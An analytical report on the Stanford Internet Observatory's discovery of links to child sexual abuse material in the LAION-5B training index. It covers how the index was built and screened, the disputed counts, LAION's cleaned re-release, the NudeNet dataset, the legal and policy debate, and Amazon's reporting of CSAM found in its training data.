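# Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B and the dispute over open training datasets

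## How LAION-5B was built and what the Stanford report found

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.85 billion images on the public web. Each entry contains an image's web address, a caption and some technical data, but not the image itself. The Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network (LAION), a German non-profit, released the index for free in March 2022 so that researchers outside the large companies could study and train models that connect pictures with text. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely copied image generator released in 2022, trained it on parts of the index.

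In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report by its chief technologist, David Thiel. Thiel (2023) showed that some of the links in LAION-5B led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a minor. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. People have since argued over who should answer for the contents of such an index, whether anyone should publish one, and how the abuse images affected the models. Much of that argument depends on how LAION made the index and how much abuse material it linked to.

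### From web pages to an index

LAION took its links from Common Crawl, a free archive of crawled web pages. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that a recent snapshot of the archive contained around three billion pages. In a web page's code, each image has a tag, which often includes "alt text", a short description for readers who cannot see the image. LAION's software searched the archive for image tags with alt text and stored each image's address with its text. People did not write these descriptions for machine learning, and many are poor captions. Some are just strings of keywords for search engines.

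LAION had to download the pictures and check them by machine to discard those that matched their captions worst. About 300 small rented computers worked through the links in parallel. The team dropped pairs with tiny image files or very short captions, then ran the rest through CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar lists. LAION scored each pair by the cosine of the angle between its two embeddings, treated as arrows in space. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the picture and text have little to do with each other. LAION threw out English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26.

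This step removed about 90 percent of roughly 50 billion candidates. Of the remaining pairs, 2.32 billion were in English, 2.26 billion were in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion were in a language the software could not determine, often because the text was only the name of a product or place.

An illegal image with a fitting caption would pass the caption check, so LAION had a separate filter for illegal content, which used the same CLIP embeddings to judge what an image probably showed. In the release announcement, *LAION-5B*, Beaumont (2022) promised only that this filter worked "to the possible extent". LAION left pornography and other offensive but legal images in the dataset and tagged them so that users could decide what to exclude. About 3 percent of the images got the tag for sexual content. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to encourage research on how to curate datasets,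 and they conceded that harmful images were likely to get past automatic filters.

People inspected samples at various stages, but nobody could have checked the whole index, which would take one person about 185 years at one second per entry. The realistic alternative was to compare the images automatically with child-protection organizations' lists of known CSAM. Thiel later faulted LAION for relying on its own tools instead of working with such an organization.

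### From an index to a store of images

LAION-5B is a list of links to images, so anyone who wants to train an image generator on it must first download the pictures. LAION offered a free program for this. Schuhmann and colleagues estimated that ten machines could download the entire dataset in seven days. The user then has several billion image files, copied from wherever the links led at the time. If a website later deletes one of its pictures, the link in LAION-5B stops working, but the user still has the copy.

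LAION accurately said that it distributed only links, but a laboratory that had used them to download the dataset held the images themselves. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quoted Thiel's conclusion that having a downloaded copy of LAION-5B, even one made as late as 2023, "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". Thiel told the outlet that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it.

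The images in a copy of the dataset also depend on when it was downloaded, because links stop working as websites close or remove pictures. A copy from the spring of 2022 would have contained images that were gone by the time anyone looked for them. LAION kept no raw copies of the pictures it fetched while compiling the index, so an outside investigator in 2023 could examine only what was still online and whatever traces the dataset's records preserved.

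### How Thiel searched

The inquiry began around September 2023 with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found an entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation. Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* nine days after the report came out. Thiel said the person who sent the tip had tried and failed to get anyone to act. Thiel's team ran the sample from the tip through an automated check and got no match, but the tip led them to ask how to establish whether such material was in the dataset. Until then, Thiel said, the evidence had been anecdotal.

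Most American institutions, including Thiel's, cannot legally view CSAM even to verify it, so investigators use hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from an image file. Child-protection bodies keep lists of the hashes of known CSAM, and a computer can check an unknown image against them without anyone viewing it. An exact hash changes if the file is altered at all, so it misses a resized copy. A perceptual hash is based on how the picture looks and still matches a slightly altered copy. The best-known perceptual system is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Neither kind can recognise an image that is not already on a list.

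The Stanford team already used PhotoDNA in its other work. It submitted addresses from LAION-5B, and Microsoft's service fetched the images and compared them. Thiel recalled a default limit of about five queries a second. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken about 37 years, so the team picked out the entries that seemed most likely to contain CSAM and checked hundreds of thousands of images, a very small part of the index. Because this was a targeted search and not a random sample, its hit rate can't be extrapolated to the rest of the dataset.

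The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view such images. C3P removed false matches, sorted the rest by type, and noted cases where it could not judge the age of the person shown. The team then used the confirmed entries to select further candidates, again in the hundreds of thousands, and ran them through PhotoDNA.

Matching of this kind finds only known images. To look for others, the team used software from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, that estimates whether a previously unknown image is CSAM. The team sent the strongest candidates to C3P. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that takes reports of CSAM, also gave the team access to a list of exact hashes, which the team compared with those already in LAION-5B's records. This method misses every altered copy, but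 it still found a number of known images because the dataset is so large.

According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, no researcher viewed abuse content. The team reported the images' URLs to NCMEC and C3P, and the images were being removed from the web when the report was published.

### What the counts mean

In Thiel's search, tools flagged 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside bodies with permission to check the material validated 1,008 of them. Human confirmation makes 1,008 the firmer number, but that does not mean the checkers cleared the other 2,218, because C3P confirmed matches only where it could. LAION's (2024) announcement of the cleaned dataset described the 1,008 as links that were still live. If that is right, some of the remainder were probably entries whose images were no longer online.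 Others may have been false matches or pictures of people of uncertain age, so 3,226 is not a count of illegal images.

A partial check on the larger figure came in April 2024, when Thiel gave LAION 3,114 distinct exact hashes and LAION found 1,714 matches in its own records, well above 1,008. The unmatched hashes were not necessarily mistakes, since an exact hash matches only identical copies of a file.

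Press reports gave different figures. David (2023), in *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* for The Verge, reported "at least 1,679" illegal images. 404 Media opened its article with 3,226 and 1,008 but later referred to at least 2,000 suspected entries that third parties had confirmed, which is inconsistent with 1,008 validations. Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023) used 1,008 and mentioned possibly thousands more suspected items, while Courthouse News used 3,226 in *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*.

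The most likely explanation is that journalists worked from different versions of the text. 404 Media had the report before publication, and Stanford's catalogue lists seven revisions after it, six between 21 and 26 December 2023 and the last on 23 April 2024. An early draft with a lower total would explain why one article contains both figures. This is an inference, since neither David nor 404 Media explains where the differing numbers came from, and the report's abstract gives no total, only "many hundreds" of known instances and many new candidates that outside parties verified. The figures of 3,226 suspected and 1,008 validated are the ones to use because it is clear what each counts.

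The 1,008 validated items are about one in 5.8 million of the index's 5.85 billion entries, and the suspected items are about one in 1.8 million. Both rates are minimums because the search covered only part of the index. They count entries, not victims or distinct images. Thiel noted that identical images recurred in the dataset, which worried him because repetition during training reinforces the images of particular victims.

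### Why the true number was probably higher

Thiel called the result a "significant undercount" and gave four reasons in the report. The industry's hash lists are incomplete, so matching against them misses any abuse image that no child-protection body has recorded. Some of the images had disappeared from the web before the search began. Thiel also had no access to the original images that LAION had examined when it built the index, and so could not recover those that had since vanished. Finally, the team decided where to look using labels from automatic tools that mark images as unsafe, so the search could easily have missed any abuse image the tools failed to flag.

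Of these, only the loss of images has a figure. About 30 percent of the links the team checked were already dead. If CSAM was as common behind the dead links as behind the live ones, the findings would represent 70 percent of the original total, which would be about 1.4 times what the team found: roughly 1,440 instead of 1,008, or 4,600 instead of 3,226. Thiel put the addition at 30 to 50 percent. He expected abuse images to disappear faster than ordinary ones because hosts remove them when they learn of them, which would make the correction larger.

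Thiel also told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the team had found, which he called a gut feeling. He did not say which count he was multiplying. The range would be about 2,000 to 5,000 if he meant the validated items, or about 6,500 to 16,000 if he meant the suspected ones. LAION later counted 2,236 links using far longer hash lists.

Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford team had scanned only LAION's dataset, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much CSAM other public collections contain. Thiel suspected that the training data for other image generators also contained CSAM to varying degrees, including where the makers keep that data secret, but he had no way to test this.

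### The withdrawal

LAION learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before its release. It later complained that Stanford had gone to the press before telling LAION, which could act on the finding, when the usual practice with security flaws is to warn the affected party first. On 19 December 2023, LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller index. It urged everyone who used LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspected material.

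LAION could not enforce that request because no central authority controlled the copies of the index that other people had made or the images that some had downloaded. The Decoder reported in *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators* that LAION aimed to finish its review and restore the dataset in the second half of January 2024. LAION did not release the cleaned version until the end of August.

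LAION (2023) said publicly that it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and had filtered its datasets before release. It described the takedown as a temporary precaution while it made sure the datasets were safe. After talks with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION also said that Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's rule on erasing personal data, required the CSAM data to be deleted immediately.

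## The case for holding the dataset's makers responsible

LAION said it had filtered its datasets before release. Its critics, among them Thiel, C3P and several AI researchers, replied that the filtering was not good enough. They argued that anyone who indexes billions of pictures from the open web should expect some of them to show child abuse, and that tools for finding known abuse images already existed. In their view, LAION should have used those tools before publishing, or restricted the index to researchers.

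### The warnings before 2023

LAION had a public warning five months before it released LAION-5B. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, LAION's earlier index of about 414 million image-text pairs. They found that words with no sexual meaning brought up pornography and depictions of rape on the search page LAION had published with the index.

Birhane and colleagues also tested LAION's tag for sexual content. They collected entries whose captions contained one of three such words and kept those that also had a sexual term in the caption or web address. LAION's software had marked only about 5 percent of the roughly 25,000 entries as unsafe. Word matching is a crude test because some of the terms have innocent uses, but the gap was wide enough to be good reason to distrust the tag.

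The audit did not confirm any CSAM, but it warned that datasets scraped from the web pick up images of sexual abuse, and it raised the question of what rate would be acceptable. At a hypothetical rate of 0.1 percent, a dataset of a billion images would contain a million images of children being assaulted. That rate is thousands of times higher than the minimum Thiel later established.

LAION's staff recognised the risk. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public chat server how it handled illegal material. According to 404 Media, lead engineer Richard Vencu replied that LAION had tried to remove such things, "but there's no guarantee all of them are out". Vencu was describing the limits of a filter and did not admit to knowing of any particular abuse image. LAION still later published an index fourteen times as large.

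A more specific warning came in August 2022, when someone on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, reported a LAION-5B entry whose caption described something related to paedophilia. In March 2023 an engineer who had worked on the dataset replied that the link was dead but they had removed the entry anyway because of the caption. Champandard, the researcher whose tip later started the Stanford inquiry, called the seven-month delay "highly questionable".

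After Champandard complained on Twitter, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM and had found none. She also objected that critics were attacking some of the company's staff as if they were paedophiles. When 404 Media asked whether Hugging Face would act against datasets found to link to CSAM, a spokesperson said yes. The spokesperson added that users are responsible for what they upload, that the company scans public content and follows up reports, and that a dataset of links to other websites is harder to police.

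Mitchell may well have been right that nobody had found any abuse material. Thiel also found no match when he checked Champandard's sample. But as Thiel explained to Hendrix, people could not legally search for the material, so their failure to find it was weak evidence that it was absent.

Google also examined LAION's data, because it had used LAION-400M to train the first version of its image generator Imagen. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, report that Google decided against releasing Imagen in 2022 after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The published description of the audit does not mention CSAM. The record before 2023 is therefore much stronger evidence that LAION was careless than that it knowingly left abuse images in place.

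### Would screening have worked?

Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's filter had relied on keywords, some of which named legal categories that an image model does not understand. Thiel said LAION could have filtered out "100% of all known samples of CSAM" while assembling the index if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. Tech Policy Press' *LAION5B, Stable Diffusion and the Original Sin of Generative AI*, citing the Stanford report, also reports that LAION never checked its links against lists of known abuse images.

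That claim depends largely on which images were "known", since hash matching catches only listed images. Several bodies keep their own lists, and an image that one of them had recorded by late 2023 may not have been on any list in early 2022. Matching would also have missed the unlisted images that Thiel found by other means.

LAION would also have needed access to the lists, which an organisation can't download without arrangements like Stanford's. The default rate limit on PhotoDNA queries was far too low for billions of images.

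A determined organisation could probably have dealt with both obstacles. A perceptual check would have been easiest during the caption check, when LAION already had every candidate picture. An exact-hash check would have been simpler still, because the dataset's records included fingerprints. LAION eventually compared those fingerprints with its partners' lists and removed the matching links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. If a child-protection body had agreed to help in 2022, LAION could have caught many of the images, though certainly not all, before anyone downloaded them.

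In its defence, LAION pointed to an August 2021 announcement describing its measures against CSAM, and said in December 2023 that it was working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British body that takes reports of such material. Thiel gave LAION credit for trying. Bryce Westlake, a professor of justice studies, told 404 Media that dataset makers are in a "no win situation" because they cannot remove every abuse image and society will accept nothing less, so they prefer that people do not know. That may explain why a developer would avoid looking, but it is a poor reason for not removing the images that a check would find.

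### NudeNet

LAION-5B's size made it hard to screen, but size does not explain what C3P found in NudeNet, a much smaller collection of more than 700,000 images. The images came from social media, image-hosting services and adult pornography websites, and researchers use the collection to build software that detects nudity. Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had offered it for download since June 2019.

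In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced that it had checked the collection by image matching and manual review. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material showing minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. C3P sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the images are no longer available there.

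C3P also found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the dataset, or had used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. Researchers who used only the classifier may not have held any of the images. But the dataset had circulated for six years among people who studied how to detect explicit images. C3P's director of technology, Lloyd Richardson, called the presence of known abuse material in such datasets "largely preventable".

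About one in 1,000 NudeNet images was flagged, against one in 5.8 million for the validated items in LAION-5B. The two rates measure different things, so they do not show that NudeNet was thousands of times worse. C3P counted a wider category, which included suspected images and other harmful pictures of minors, while the LAION-5B figure covers only CSAM that outsiders confirmed. C3P's staff could also lawfully look at the pictures, which Stanford's team could not, and Stanford's rate is a minimum. NudeNet's makers also set out to collect nude images, whereas most of LAION-5B has nothing to do with nudity.

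### Releasing the index to everyone

Thiel also told O'Brien and Hadero that a scrape of the entire internet "should have been confined to a research operation, if anything", and that LAION should not have released it openly without much more rigorous attention. Part of the reason for checking a dataset before release is that it is hard to repair afterwards without exposing what was removed. Thiel had begun the project hoping to find and remove the bad entries, but the sites that host datasets keep a history of changes, so anyone who compared the versions before and after a correction would get a list of links to CSAM.

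Birhane and colleagues asked in 2021 whether an organisation should release a dataset it cannot clean. They acknowledged that if the answer is no, only large companies could publish such datasets. Cleaning a dataset also costs far more than collecting one. LAION estimated that $5,000 would buy at least another billion samples, while ImageNet's creators had struggled for years to correct their older collection of fewer than 15 million images.

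They preferred a licence that limited LAION-400M to non-commercial research, instead of one that allowed almost any use. They did not want LAION to retract the dataset, because researchers would lose the chance to study it and copies would still circulate. Their audit supports the complaint that LAION released the dataset carelessly, but it gives less support to the view that LAION should never have shared the index.

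LAION was one of several parties that could have stopped the images. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, told O'Brien and Hadero that it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan and filter what it took from the archive. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to focus on dataset compilers in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. Compilers draw on a huge number of websites and supply a huge number of users, so correcting a dataset affects every model later trained on it. LAION's developers had advised against using LAION-5B in deployed products without careful investigation, but Hong and colleagues note that companies trained commercial image generators on it anyway.

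Academic reviewers also had a chance to object. In 2022 the LAION-5B paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Accounts of its ethics review conflict. *DataComp* (2023), which describes a successor dataset also released as links, reports that the review found no serious ethical issues. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, writes that the reviews raised severe concerns about harmful and copyrighted material, but that the ethics reviewers recommended acceptance because the dataset would circulate anyway. Either account could fit a review that ended in approval. NeurIPS (2022) said that year's ethics reviews were meant to inform authors, not to exclude papers, so acceptance did not certify that the dataset was safe.

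### What copying does to victims

Child-protection workers object to the existence of the copies, regardless of their effect on a model. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that such groups want to stop people viewing and spreading the images and to get them offline entirely. Each download of a training dataset works against that aim by creating copies that can outlast the original. A person shown in one of the images has no practical way to find out who has a copy.

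Sexton, who spoke months before the Stanford report, also described what it means for victims to know that a machine that "learned from their abuse" can create other images. Richardson expected victims to be disgusted but probably not surprised, because their images had circulated for years while the industry neglected reasonable technical measures. Richardson also feared that offenders would use image generators to make new pictures of known victims, even those who are now adults.

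Pictures of Canadian victims were among those in LAION-5B, according to CKPG Today's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023), although Richardson did not say how many. The low rate of abuse images in the index matters for judging what a model might have learned, but it is little comfort here, because a victim's image is still a copy even among billions of unrelated pictures.

### Links, possession and the right to look

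United States federal law forbids possessing or sending CSAM, including stored data that a computer can turn into an image. It is less clear whether the laboratories that had downloaded LAION-5B committed a crime, because the main federal possession offence applies to people who act knowingly. Thiel told Hendrix that the laws were aimed at more intentional conduct than having a thousand such images among nearly six billion, and that nobody was sure how they applied. Anyone who kept an unscreened copy after December 2023 would find it harder to claim they did not know it contained CSAM.

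LAION responds that it offers only links. Hong and colleagues report that one of the dataset's developers gave a similar reply to a person whose medical records were in LAION-5B, saying that the website was responsible because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". This legal defence is uncertain, and Vencu had written in 2021 that distributing a link to such an image could be deemed illegal. 404 Media reported that no precedent established who is responsible when a scraping tool gathers illegal images, and that the status of links under American law was unclear. LAION is also German, so resolving the question under American law would not settle its own legal position.

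American law did not require anyone to search for CSAM. Online service providers must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it, but it is doubtful whether the publisher of a dataset counts as such a provider. The duty that critics accuse LAION of neglecting was moral and professional.

Researchers need special permission to examine such material. Westlake sends it to colleagues in Canada, where the law makes exceptions for research. The IWF works under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales. At Purdue University in Indiana, two researchers have law-enforcement status and work in a secured police facility. Critics without such arrangements could point to suspicious captions but could not lawfully prove what the pictures showed. LAION held the records and could have asked one of the authorised bodies to check them.

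### Proposals on screening

Gupta wants strict liability for anyone who releases unvetted web-scale data, which would make publishers answerable without proof of fault. C3P asks for less. It wants distributors and users of datasets to take appropriate steps to keep abuse images out, distributors to offer a way to report them, and university ethics boards to ask where training data comes from. It also calls for legislation. The experts interviewed for the Wilson Center's *Combatting AI-Generated CSAM* agreed that keeping CSAM out of training data is crucial.

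In the United States, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill on 22 July 2025 that would encourage screening but not require it. The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, one year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped training data. It covers developers and people who specialise in compiling such data, which seems to include LAION.

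The incentive is legal protection. Courts would have to dismiss claims against a developer or data collector over screening done under the framework, unless the defendant had acted with intent, malice, recklessness or gross negligence. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), which cites the LAION-5B finding as a reason for the bill, says that developers acting in good faith would not be punished for accidentally handling CSAM. The bill's text may not go that far, because it bars any "cause of action", which ordinarily means a civil claim, and researchers avoid looking for CSAM because they fear criminal prosecution.

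Legilist's tracking page, *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), showed no action on the bill as of June 2026 beyond its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. The Senate moved faster on the ENFORCE Act, a measure against offenders that would punish people who use AI to make or distribute CSAM as severely as those who deal in other forms of it. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025) announced the Senate's approval in December 2025.

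## The case for keeping datasets open, and the cleaned re-release

LAION accepted that its filters had missed links to abuse material, but not that it should have kept the index private. When it announced Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, it argued that researchers need web-scale data to study foundation models, the large general-purpose models that improve with more data and computing power. Nobody can reproduce a study of such a model without its training data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not disclose the training data for their closed models, and the makers of open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, which anyone can download and run, do not disclose theirs either.

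LAION overstated its case when it called research on its datasets "fully reproducible", because the datasets are lists of links, and links can stop working. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10 percent of the LAION-5B links used in its experiments were already dead. A laboratory that downloads the index can still tell which pictures it is missing, which outsiders cannot do with a closed developer's dataset.

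LAION also argued that openness makes a dataset safer because anyone can inspect it and report faults, as programmers do with open-source software. Thiel's report is the best evidence for this. He told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because the developers had been open about their training material. He had expected people to conclude that open-source models were the problem, and he disagreed with colleagues who thought such models should not exist.

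But the index had already been public for almost 21 months when the report came out, and most people who downloaded it could not lawfully check a suspicious entry. Open inspection works much better for finding poor captions, duplicates or bias than for finding CSAM.

LAION said in its announcement that a small non-profit could not clean up the public web alone. About 1,000 links to known abuse images still worked more than a year after it assembled the index, and it urged law enforcement to pursue the sites that hosted them. Thiel found that many large platforms also miss images because they scan pictures only when users upload them, before a child-protection body may have listed the image, and never scan those posted before the scanning began. He suggested that they rescan old content. In the same announcement, LAION took "full accountability" for the accuracy of its publications, and a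 legal disclaimer at the end denied responsibility for whatever the links lead to.

### The dispute over disclosure

LAION complained mainly that its only warning of Stanford's report came from Bloomberg, a day before publication. It compared the finding to a security flaw and said that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or even months, and that a private warning would have let LAION act sooner.

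The timeline supports part of this complaint. Thiel's team began work around September 2023 and LAION-5B stayed online until 19 December, so people could keep downloading it while the team gathered evidence. Stanford also shared the study with 404 Media before publication. LAION took the index down as soon as it knew, and it would probably have done the same in October if it had known then.

The comparison with a security flaw is imperfect, however. Withdrawing an index does not affect copies people already have, and many of those people learned from the publicity that they should check their copies. Stanford had also reported the images to NCMEC and C3P, which can ask websites to remove them.

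Stanford does not seem to have publicly answered the complaint. When the cleaned dataset came out, Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements and said the next step was to deal with the models already trained on the old one, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

### Removing links without revealing them

Because deleting only the bad links would have revealed which ones they were, Thiel concluded that people should stop using such datasets unless someone "substantially reformulated" them. He suggested removing explicit material, images of children, or pictures whose artists had opted out. He did not want researchers to lose the data altogether, because some still needed to study how Stable Diffusion 1.5 was made. He hoped to find a safer way to recombine what was left.

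LAION deleted the links to CSAM together with a much larger number of other links. To find the CSAM without opening the links, it compared hashes of the indexed images with its partners' lists of known CSAM. LAION had computed these hashes in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning, an attack in which someone slips false pictures into a dataset. Users could check a downloaded picture against its recorded hash and reject a substitute.

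LAION says it removed about 65 million entries in all, most of them because its automatic filters had marked them as suspicious. Someone who compares the two versions can see every removed entry but can't tell which ones matched a list. An organisation with an old copy can make the same comparison and delete everything removed from the index, without learning which files were illegal.

This was less drastic than what Thiel had proposed. LAION offered a version without most of the sexual images, but neither version excludes pictures of children in general. Human Rights Watch, an international rights group, gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might expose private information about children. None of the pictures showed abuse. LAION could confirm only some of the privacy concerns, but it removed every link that matched the group's list.

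### What LAION removed

C3P and the IWF together supplied about 16.2 million hashes, nearly all for image files and a few for web addresses. Thiel supplied a much shorter list from the Stanford investigation.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Distinct links removed | | 2,236 |

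The three match counts add up to 2,861, not 2,236. LAION does not explain the difference, but some links probably matched more than one list. According to LAION, the 2,236 links include all 1,008 that outside bodies had validated for Stanford.

Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions. LAION removed the 65 million entries from the larger one, "research", and about 176 million from "research-safe", including most of the sexual images. Anyone who wants either version must give their affiliation and accept conditions on Hugging Face. LAION strongly advises against using the data in industry or finished products, but the licence still allows commercial use, contrary to what Birhane and colleagues had recommended for LAION-400M.

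LAION says the new dataset has 5,526,641,167 pairs. This total must refer to the larger of the two versions, since the three parts listed on LAION's Hugging Face page add up to about 5.52 billion pairs for that version and about 5.35 billion for the safer one. The larger version has about 320 million fewer pairs than the original 5.85 billion. The stated removals account for only 65 million of the missing pairs, which leaves roughly 260 million unexplained.

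Dead links are one possible reason for the gap. If a picture had disappeared before LAION computed the hashes, LAION could not have compared it with the lists. LAION says the new dataset contains only links it has checked, so it may have dropped every entry without a hash. But it also says it had hashes for all the original images, and it has not confirmed any explanation. Anyone who cleans an old copy by comparing it with the new index will delete about 320 million entries instead of the "few dozen million" that LAION describes.

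### Is 2,236 an upper limit?

LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and said the figure refuted claims that the original index held many thousands. Since many of the links were probably dead, the figure is an upper limit on how many of LAION's matches led to abuse images, but the index could have linked to more abuse images than LAION matched.

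LAION looked only for exact matches, so it would have missed altered copies of known abuse images and any unlisted images. Thiel's team had found more by using perceptual matching and software that looks for unlisted images. By LAION's own counts, the C3P and IWF lists together can account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only the hashes from Thiel. If LAION had used only those two large lists, the same reasoning would have given it an "upper bound" of 1,147 or less.

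The count also excludes images that disappeared from the web before early 2023. LAION says its lists are current to July 2024, but according to its own chronology, it received the last one in April.

LAION also estimated that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were dead. It subtracted the 1,008 live links that Stanford had found, reasoning that both investigations had used the same information from C3P. But Stanford had tested only a small part of the index, so some of the 1,228 may have been live links that it never tried.

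LAION's count is still good evidence that the index contained at most a few thousand exact copies of listed images. The cleaned dataset may also be safer than the count suggests, because the 65 million other deletions probably included some abuse images that matched no list. Nobody has measured how many of these unlisted images were deleted or how many remain.

### Who uses the new dataset, and what happened to the old one

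Researchers have continued to use LAION's data. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 image-text pairs from the safer version because the original was no longer available. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) introduced a subset of Re-LAION-5B with more systematic captions.

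*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection, with 103.8 million images for training image generators, 46.3 million of them from the English part of LAION-5B. The team kept a LAION image only if it also appeared in the safer Re-LAION version. This removed 1.29 million images. Three detectors of sexual content then removed another 1.19 million from the combined sources. The team trained an image generator on MONET alone and got competitive results. LAION had said its data would make this kind of open research possible.

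The comparison with Re-LAION could protect only the LAION part of MONET. Another 18.5 million images came from COYO, a separate collection drawn from Common Crawl. For these, Aubin and colleagues describe the detectors and a small manual check for sexual content. LAION concluded from its own investigation that filters alone are not reliable enough, and that anyone who compiles web data should also get hash lists from organisations such as C3P and the IWF.

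It is hard to say how many other people use the release. The English part of the safer version had 1,781 downloads in one month and about 12,100 in another. Hugging Face lists 33 models as trained on it, but some came out before the re-release in August 2024, so the list is not evidence that developers have switched.

Even less is known about copies of the original. Hugging Face has disabled at least two that other users had re-uploaded. Its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, mentions "legal issues" and directs visitors to Re-LAION-5B. LAION urged every laboratory with an old copy to clean it or switch to the new release, but no public record shows how many did.

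### Amazon's closed training data

Large companies also scrape the web for training data, but they rarely let outsiders see what they collect. Amazon's scans of such data are the best-documented case. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The newspaper ran the story under a headline saying that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet.

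Bloomberg learned in January 2026 that none of Amazon's CSAM reports concerned AI-generated images, according to Bloomberg's article in The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon had used a tool to compare data for training its models with hashes of known CSAM, and removed whatever the tool flagged. It deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", so the tool flagged even doubtful matches. NCMEC complained that Amazon gave almost no information about where the images came from, which left investigators with nothing to pursue. Amazon replied that it did not have those details because the data came from outside sources.

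Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, wrote to NCMEC on the day the article appeared. The letter, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, blamed much of the confusion on a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form. A company might tick it for a newly generated image, a user's attempt to make one, or an old photograph in training data. At least 78 percent of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 therefore involved no AI-generated CSAM. Journalists had repeated the mistake for six months, and it also appeared in the press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models. The New York Times had corrected its article the next day to say that the total included attempts to make images, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that this still did not describe what Amazon had found.

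NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was modernising the form, but that a better form would not help if companies left out the details. Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC had learned only the week before that many of the reports were false matches.

In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked about its reports, Amazon (2026) said that its tool had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025 and that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The flagged total was therefore about 250 times too high. Amazon withdrew the other reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed images, although it had said in January that it lacked such details. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes significant improvements in Amazon's reporting in early 2026.

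Amazon's loose matching led it to report more than a million harmless files, while LAION's exact matching could not detect altered copies. Amazon, the closed developer, still did better on screening because it removed the flagged files before training its models, whereas LAION published its links before checking them against any list.

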